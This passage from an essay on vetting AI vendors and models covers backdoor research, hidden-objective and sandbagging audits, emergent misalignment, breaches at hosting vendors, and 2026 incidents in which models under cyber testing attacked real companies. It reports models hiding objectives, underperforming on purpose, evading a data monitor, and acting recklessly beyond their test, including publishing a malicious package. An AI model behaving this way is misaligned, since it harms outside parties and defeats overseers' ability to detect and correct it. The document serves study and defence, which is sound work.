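The developer Eric Hartford correctly objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had produced no evidence of a backdoor, or of a downloaded model sending data to China. CAISI's evaluation did show that the models were easy to manipulate. Weak safety training can cause this, but a company that gives an agent access to its email has good reason to care whatever the cause.

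CAISI also works for a government that wants American models to win. When CAISI published the evaluation, the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government's interest in the results doesn't make the measurements wrong, and other laboratories can repeat many of them on the same weights. It is a greater concern for choices such as which American models to use for comparison.

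A buyer who relied on the earlier finding on cost, for example, would have had the wrong answer within a year. In 2025 the evaluators found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task.

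CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Cursor used the later Kimi K2.5 and changed it with further training, so the evaluation was only background information for Cursor and even weaker evidence for its customers. Further training creates a need for new tests of the finished product, as Huahai's new process for valsartan did.

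By the middle of 2026, the best open-weight models were not far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June, with American models from the previous winter. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to a model about six months older, and it matched one about four months older at attacking computer systems.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3 together. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that, given initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated network, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The model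 can therefore carry out the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

These evaluations mostly measure how a model responds to requests. They are good at finding weak safeguards but poor at finding a backdoor, because the evaluators don't know the trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10^15 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all.

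### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers can do better than guess at random, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there is a limit to what any test can achieve. They imagine a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example by approving or refusing loan applications. The company is dishonest and wants to be able to change the decision on any application by altering it slightly.

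One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of the input. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean model. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will expose the backdoor.

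This proof covers a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the extra component, so the researchers gave another construction that hides the backdoor even from people who have the complete model and the training data. It works for simple networks in which the trainer draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and does everything else honestly. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve, and that is related to the problems some newer encryption standards rely on.

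Both results depend on such assumptions about which problems are hard, and on a trainer who sets out to build the backdoor mathematically. The stronger result has been proved only for these simple networks, not for large language models, so it doesn't show that Kimi or any other commercial model could hide a backdoor this well. But it does rule out any scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model, even with full access to the weights and data.

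Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network whose backdoor survives the usual method of adjusting weights. To counter the random-weights attack, they discuss controlling the source of the randomness, for example by having the customer supply the random numbers and verify that the trainer used them. A buyer can't do that after downloading a finished model. The buyer would need the maker's cooperation during training, or signed records of the training.

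### Microsoft's scanner

Most attackers would probably use an easier method, such as poisoning the training data, which can leave traces in the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner that looks for these traces. Someone using the scanner needs the model's files but doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

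The scanner works because models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation and collects what the model writes, which often includes fragments of its fine-tuning data. If the model has a backdoor, some of these fragments are likely to contain the trigger, which narrows an otherwise impossible search to a list of candidates.

The scanner then puts each candidate into ordinary prompts and measures the model's internal activity. A working trigger tends to make the output much less varied, because it pushes the model toward one fixed response. It also changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another rather than to the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and returns the most suspicious ones.

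The team tested 47 models with backdoors. In 41 of them the trigger produced a fixed phrase, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six inserted weaknesses into code, and the scanner recovered working triggers for five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. False alarms matter less here than in screening data, because the user receives a suspected trigger and can try it.

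The scanner missed five of the 41 simpler backdoors, although the researchers had planted them by standard methods and hadn't tried to defeat it. An attacker who can run the scanner could keep training the model until it no longer leaks the poisoned examples, just as Claude practised against Anthropic's data monitor. The method also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, so a backdoor that subtly changed the advice in long answers would give it less to detect.

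The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, about 74 times as many, so a clean result on Kimi would be weaker evidence than the 88% suggests. A buyer should still run the scan, since it needs no training and might catch a careless attacker. Buyers can't use the scanner on a model they reach only over the internet.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

A model can also have an undesirable aim that is always active and needs no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with such an aim and asked four teams to find it.

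The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models scored highly. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

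The teams knew only that something might be wrong with the model. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. An odd part could give a team a subject to search for in the training data, which contained the invented documents.

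This suggests that access matters, but there were only four teams, and the one with less access may also have differed in skill or luck. The successful teams received both weights and data, so their results don't show which helped more. The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because the documents described the flaws openly. Subliminal learning shows that training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it.

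Later experiments suggest that access to the training data made a large difference, although the comparison with the human teams is rough. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers gave the same task to an AI agent that could question the model and use the interpretability tools but could not see the training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

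*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools more broadly. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that only sent prompts, particularly when a second model wrote many varied prompts. Tools for examining the weights sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful, so access to the weights is not enough if the auditor can't use them well.

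But some tests require access to a model's weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied models trained to hide their abilities during tests. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones by their answers, because they imitated weaker models well. Brief further training, sometimes on a single correct example, restored the hidden abilities. It also improved some ordinary models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding abilities. For a buyer that mainly wants to know what a model can do, the method is still more informative than prompting alone.

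Cursor was well placed to run such tests on Kimi K2.5, since it had the weights, the computing power and a skilled research team, and it knew what data it had added. It did not have Moonshot's training data, and training data was probably the most useful evidence in the hidden-objective experiment. Moonshot might refuse to hand over its data for commercial reasons, but it could let an auditor submit searches and see only the matching passages. An auditor who found something odd in the weights could then search the data for the cause.

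## Fine-tuning and hosting vendors: Fireworks and the OpenRouter tests

Fireworks AI, the firm through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5, fine-tunes and hosts open-weight models for other companies. A buyer gives the vendor training examples and its users' questions, and often a key to fetch more data from the buyer's storage. The vendor may also choose the base model or the numerical precision at which it runs. The buyer must usually trust the vendor's word that it trained on only the agreed data, or that the model running today is the one the buyer tested last month.

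### The Fireworks intrusions of October 2026

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the two bulletins that followed. In the first, Fireworks said the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic.

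In its second bulletin, on 9 November, Fireworks reported that outside investigators had found the intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. Attackers had breached a cloud company that hosted its research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to enter Fireworks' development machines and run their own program. A customer who took the first bulletin to mean that its datasets had not been accessed would have been misled for a month. Fireworks may still have been honest, because early in an investigation "no evidence of access" often means that nobody has examined the relevant logs yet.

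Fireworks blames the breach on a group that steals and sells access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution is the company's own. Fireworks also said it had found no impact on its main hosting and training products.

Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud environment for the vendor that held drivers' licence data. The attackers read the data on 7 October using the vendor's valid credentials, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Alerts designed to catch outsiders are unlikely to detect a login with an approved vendor's credentials. Alerts for unusual volumes or unfamiliar network addresses would have had a better chance. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Notices in three states cover about 7,870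 people, but Uber has given no total.

The attackers obtained transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant of Notion, which makes workplace software. According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and most could not be matched to a customer. This protects the people who wrote the messages, but it also makes it hard for Notion to warn them. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. A host has to process a conversation to answer it, but attackers can take it weeks later only if someone has stored it.

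Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a longer route. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on the data. The attackers got the key from Fireworks and copied the records. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, including API keys belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. Starting from those credentials, the attackers entered some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, where they found archived source code, support conversations and more credentials.

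On 29 October they used one of these to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code in the cache from which Cursor distributes extensions. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic's only connection to the chain was its name on the extension.

The key that Cursor issued could read the bucket but not write to it. This probably prevented something worse, because with write access the attackers could have planted poisoned examples in data that Cursor might later train on. Read-only access doesn't prevent copying, though. Cursor has since tried to restrict its credentials so that they work only from the expected location. That should stop someone who uses a stolen key elsewhere, but not someone operating from the vendor's own machines, as the attackers were on 24 October.

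Sharing less would have been the surest protection. Cursor could have scanned the records for credentials before sharing them and withdrawn old records once Fireworks no longer needed them. Cursor controlled both steps, so even the most thorough audit of Fireworks would not have revealed that Cursor had skipped them.

### Correct work that makes a model worse

None of the companies has reported damage to a model. A fine-tuning vendor can damage one even if no intruder is involved and the vendor does exactly what the contract requires.

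The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security hole. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

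Models did not become misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical with and without that stated reason, so the harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A reviewer who looked only at the answers in the dataset could not have told the harmful version from the harmless one.

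OpenAI's service did nothing wrong. It trained on the file it received and returned a model that had learned the task. If a contract had defined success as writing code like the examples, the buyer would have had to accept the model.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one company. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, while 99% remained coherent, so the models did not seem broken. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, and in another case the team produced it by training a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. A vendor's adapter is therefore not safe just because it is much smaller than a whole new model.

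Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the scoring rewards wrong answers. They also found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, that predicted which models would misbehave. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour, so a buyer who notices the problem can fix it easily. But the researchers measured recovery with their own tests, and another study gives reason to be careful about that.

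*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat in training environments and had become misaligned more generally. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A buyer who tested it only by chatting with it would have approved it.

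### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

In those experiments, something was wrong with the training data. Safeguards can also weaken when nothing is.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this training survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. That was an attack, but harmless data also weakened the safeguards, which is more worrying for ordinary buyers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from around 5% to more than 30%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from under 1% to between 15% and 20%.

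Some harmless training data weakens a model's safety much more than the rest. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for benign examples whose effect on the weights resembled that of harmful ones. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 of these made it comply with more than 70% of harmful test requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which no sensible content filter would remove.

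One explanation is that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Those words, such as an apology or an agreement, tend to determine whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning on helpful answers changes them because those answers all start directly on the task. This fits the finding about lists but doesn't explain emergent misalignment, in which the model volunteers harmful views in reply to innocent questions.

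These experiments used models several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how fine-tuning would affect a 2026 model. Developers have had time to improve their safeguards, and some fine-tuning services mix in safety examples or screen the finished model. But the studies do show that clean data and an honest vendor don't guarantee a safe model, so a buyer has to test the finished model.

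### What to test again after each training run

A buyer should first send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training, with the same instructions that the product will use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in harmful answers, such as from 5% to 8%, the buyer needs to send roughly 1,050 requests to each version.

Refusal tests are not sufficient, because Betley and colleagues' model still turned down most openly harmful requests. The buyer also needs open-ended questions on subjects unrelated to the training, and it has to ask each of them many times. If a model gives a misaligned answer with probability p, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

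n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

That is about 50 answers if p is 6%, 300 if it is 1%, and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

The last figure matters because of another experiment in the same study, in which the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A buyer can't try every possible trigger, but it can at least format its questions like the training examples and include names, tags and phrases that recur in them. If the product will act as an agent, the buyer should also run simulated tasks with tools, for the reason that MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Ordinary tests of ability, which a buyer is most likely to run anyway, come last.

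The buyer should repeat the whole set of tests after a change to the data mixture, a new version of the base model, or a second round of training on top of the first. A change to the mixture matters because clean data can activate poison that had little effect alone. The buyer should test the model at the endpoint its users will use, because the vendor may have lowered its precision or merged an adapter after the training team approved it. The buyer depends on the vendor to report such changes, so the quality agreement should list them by name, including changes as ordinary as Huahai's change of solvent.

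Testing cannot settle whether the vendor did extra training that the buyer didn't order. A buyer that receives the weights can confirm that they descend from the agreed base model and see which ones changed, but it can't tell from the changes which training examples caused them. It could pay for a second run with the same data, perhaps at another vendor, and compare how the two models behave. Two runs will differ a little even if neither vendor added anything, so this would expose only a large addition.

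### Two million prompts with bait

A promise about data is even harder to check by testing the model, because a host that keeps every prompt gives the same answers as one that keeps none. The security company Dragos instead checked AI services by sending them prompts that each contained unique bait. It sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services from July to November 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The bait included passwords, web links, host names and keys to Amazon's cloud service that existed nowhere else, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos*. The Amazon keys worked, but opened only an empty account. When somebody tried one, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

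Moore published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Attackers had been stealing data from at least three hosting providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. If a customer had sent them a questionnaire about breaches before then, all three could have truthfully answered that they knew of none.

In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the keys within hours and tried to create their own users. Because the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

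Many of the prompts had a "zero data retention" flag, which tells the provider not to routinely store them after answering. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had this flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The flag only limits what the provider saves, so it doesn't stop an intruder from reading requests as they arrive.

Other leaks involved no intruder. One marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller that turns on logging can keep everything. The people Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They were trying the stolen logins by hand, one at a time.

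Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI developer had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no retention or no data collection. On 24 November the Chinese company MiniMax published an explanation of similar behaviour. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It says it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

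That explanation is plausible, because security software often visits links to look for malware. Large American providers also visited some of Dragos's links. But a private link can itself be a secret, and a customer who asked for no retention would not expect such links to be logged. Atlas Cloud, a reseller of MiniMax's models, told users to treat any secret they had sent to several of those models as exposed.

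### OpenRouter's response, and what bait cannot catch

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many hosting companies, so it does some of their work of choosing a supplier. It announced its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also notified all customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

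The 125 endpoints include some that Dragos had flagged and others from which OpenRouter withdrew the status as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and they may not be the three in which Dragos found attackers. OpenRouter links to notices from the hosting companies Novita, Phala and Together, and says that some affected providers have published nothing. Together's notice concerns prompts leaked in June and July.

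OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, and it will require evidence before it restores the label to any endpoint. These changes, which an outside researcher prompted, are a considerable improvement, since the label seems to have rested largely on providers' stated policies.

The tests detect snooping only if a planted key is used or a link is opened. Somebody who reads prompts to learn a competitor's plans has no reason to try an Amazon key, and a careful thief may recognise the keys as a trap. A provider that quietly stores prompts for its own training would also go undetected unless its systems happened to open the links. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that prompts are private, though a positive one is close to proof that somebody read them.

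The number of baited prompts also affects whether a test detects theft. Suppose an attacker copies all traffic for one hour in a week. A customer who sends one baited prompt a day, at a random time, has about a 4% chance of having one copied. A customer who sends one every ten minutes will have about six copied. Dragos could afford two million prompts, and the short periods of theft in October suggest that a much smaller test might have found nothing.

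When a request passes through several companies, the bait also doesn't show which one leaked it. According to the account on anoni.net, Dragos stressed that every company along the way can see the full prompt and answer. A tester can narrow the search by sending separate baited prompts directly to each host. Customers can also reduce the problem by dealing directly with the host instead of a reseller. They can run the model on their own hardware too, but Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

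### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

Open-weight models create another difficulty because a dozen companies may sell nominally the same model. In 2025 Moonshot began publishing a comparison of outside hosts, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It focuses on tool calls, the structured instructions a model outputs to make a program do something, such as search a file. An agent is of little use if it makes these calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format.

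Moonshot sends the same requests to its own service and to each host. It measures how often the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's, and the share of tool calls that follow the required format. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 of 2,000 requests, a host's model does so on 400, and the two agree on 350 of these. The host's precision is 350/400, or 87.5%, and its recall is 350/500, or 70%. Moonshot combines precision and recall into the F1 score, which here is 2 × 350 / (400 + 500), or about 78%. Even a perfect copy scores below 100%, because the model's choices are partly random.

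The published results varied widely between hosts. Much of the trouble seems to have been carelessness, since Moonshot advised the hosts to use the correct software version, label tool calls in the form the model expects and enforce the format while the model writes. The last step also shows a weakness of the second measure, because a host can force every call into a valid format without improving what the model puts in it.

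Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with these hosts, so it benefits if they look worse. It published the test so that others could repeat it, which is a fair answer to that concern but also lets a host recognise the test requests and send them to its best machines. The comparison covers only tool use, so it does not check whether the safeguards still work.

### Detecting a substituted model

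*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a more general test that compares everything the model writes. The buyer sends each prompt several times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. A stock of answers from a trusted copy can be used in place of the copy itself.

The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Call this similarity k. For answers x and x′ from the trusted copy and y and y′ from the host, the test computes

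D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the models are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and D is close to zero. To find out how far D can be from zero by chance, the buyer can compare batches of answers from the trusted copy with one another.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting various changes to the model, including lower precision. In the summer of 2024, the researchers ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that sold Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Even if the test wrongly flagged one unmodified endpoint in 20, false alarms would account for only one or two of the 11. The test can't show why the answers differed, because a cheaper model, lower precision, a hidden instruction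 and a software fault can all give the same result. A host may also have disclosed some of these in its documentation.

A host can make substitution much harder to detect by sending only some requests to a different model. If it diverts a fraction f of all requests, the expected value of D is f² times what it would be for a complete substitution. At 10%, the expected value is a hundredth as large, so the buyer would need far more answers to detect the substitution, while the host would still save money on a tenth of its traffic.

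Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined such evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting random switching between models and slightly compressed versions of the same model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are better evidence, because a small change in the weights shifts them even when the chosen words stay the same. But many services don't provide these probabilities, and those that do can stop. More fundamentally, the buyer of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare with the service. It can save answers from the day it approved the model and compare later ones with them, which would reveal a change but not whether the model was the promised one to begin with.

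## Irregular: one testing firm, four AI developers

The firm that tests a developer's models is also a supplier. It often receives unreleased models with some safeguards switched off to measure what they can do. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that the developers ran with the same firm, Irregular.

Irregular has about 50 employees and offices in Israel and the United States. It builds simulated computer networks where developers can test how well a model carries out attacks. The tests in question were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

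### What Anthropic found

Anthropic began looking because of a separate accident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. This escape did not involve the open connection at Irregular, although The Next Web (2026) listed it with the Irregular cases.

Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its own cybersecurity tests and started searching their records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed any of the incidents, and neither had the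 two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

Four of the six runs hit the same company, whose name matched the fictional target's. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from it and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company unrelated to the exercise, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

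In September Anthropic added a fourth incident to its count, which it found in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026, so the fault had existed in at least some of the tests for about six months before anyone noticed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar severity.

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, which was unlikely to reveal the problem. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer would also have had to distinguish the real attacks from the simulated ones, often hundreds of steps into a run. But in a misconfigured environment the connection was open from the start of every run, whether or not the model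 used it, so testing the connection would have worked far better than reading transcripts.

### What each company seems to have assumed

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Neither company has published the contract or the messages between them, so outsiders have to infer what the misunderstanding was.

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so Anthropic very likely thought that Irregular's environment was sealed. Irregular's own assumption is harder to establish. Its August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access.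 If so, Irregular may have used its normal setup because nobody had clearly asked for a different one.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a simpler mistake. He told Bloomberg on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, since the first known incident was in January. The two explanations are compatible. If tests normally have an internet connection, someone has to remember to turn it off for a sealed test, and each company could have assumed that the other had checked this.

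The same check would have exposed the error in either case. Before a run, someone at either company could have tried to open a public web page from the machine the model would use. If the page loaded, the prompt was wrong. The check takes seconds and serves the same purpose as a drug maker's identity test. A quality agreement could have specified who had to do it.

Lahav also cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. This deadline may explain why nobody read the logs carefully, but it is a poor explanation for skipping such a short check.

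Irregular also assumed that the target company was fictional. It normally checks that an invented name is not in use, but this time it missed a little-known real domain. Irregular blamed human oversight in its post, but added that someone can register a matching domain after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are different failures and that Irregular did not say which one occurred. If the domain already existed when the test was designed, checking again before each run will help only if the new check is better than the one that missed it.

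### Four disclosures in seven weeks

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, and says that it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. The public found out more slowly:

| Developer | When its models entered real systems | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and again from April | Its own announcement on 30 July, with the January case added in September |
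| OpenAI | No date published | Its own announcement on 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | A press report on 6 August, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | May | A press report on 18 September, which Google confirmed |

OpenAI (2026) described one real website that its model had mistaken for the fictional target. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. These figures can't be added to Anthropic's to get the number of victims, because models from several developers attacked the same domain.

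On 7 August an Irregular spokesperson called the three cases then known "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or the statement was wrong.

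The August post also traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," Woodward said. A contractor may have good reason not to name a customer before the customer is ready, but Irregular could have given the number without naming anyone.

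### A supplier failure or a model failure

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argued that a single misconfigured environment is "a story about supplier management", whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be a story about capability. Irregular similarly saw nothing notable in how any particular model had behaved, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it.

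Anthropic at first took much the same view. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Its main evidence came from the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from other systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the run, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real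 from about 11% to 88%, but the model was no less likely to act outside the test environment. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless. These replays are artificial because each began after the model had already spent some time on the task. But other evidence also suggests that the open connection was not the whole problem. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, while Gemini stopped once it realised it had reached real companies. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions against real targets in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, and a misconfiguration cannot explain those actions because the institute had deliberately provided internet access.

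The supplier and the models both failed. Anthropic believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents, so the supplier's mistake was necessary for the harm. But a sealed environment would not have made the models less reckless, and they could have behaved the same way wherever they had a legitimate connection. The developers' supervision was a third weakness. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company contained its models, watched for unusual activity and authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

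### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It said at the end of August that it follows these rules internally and has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

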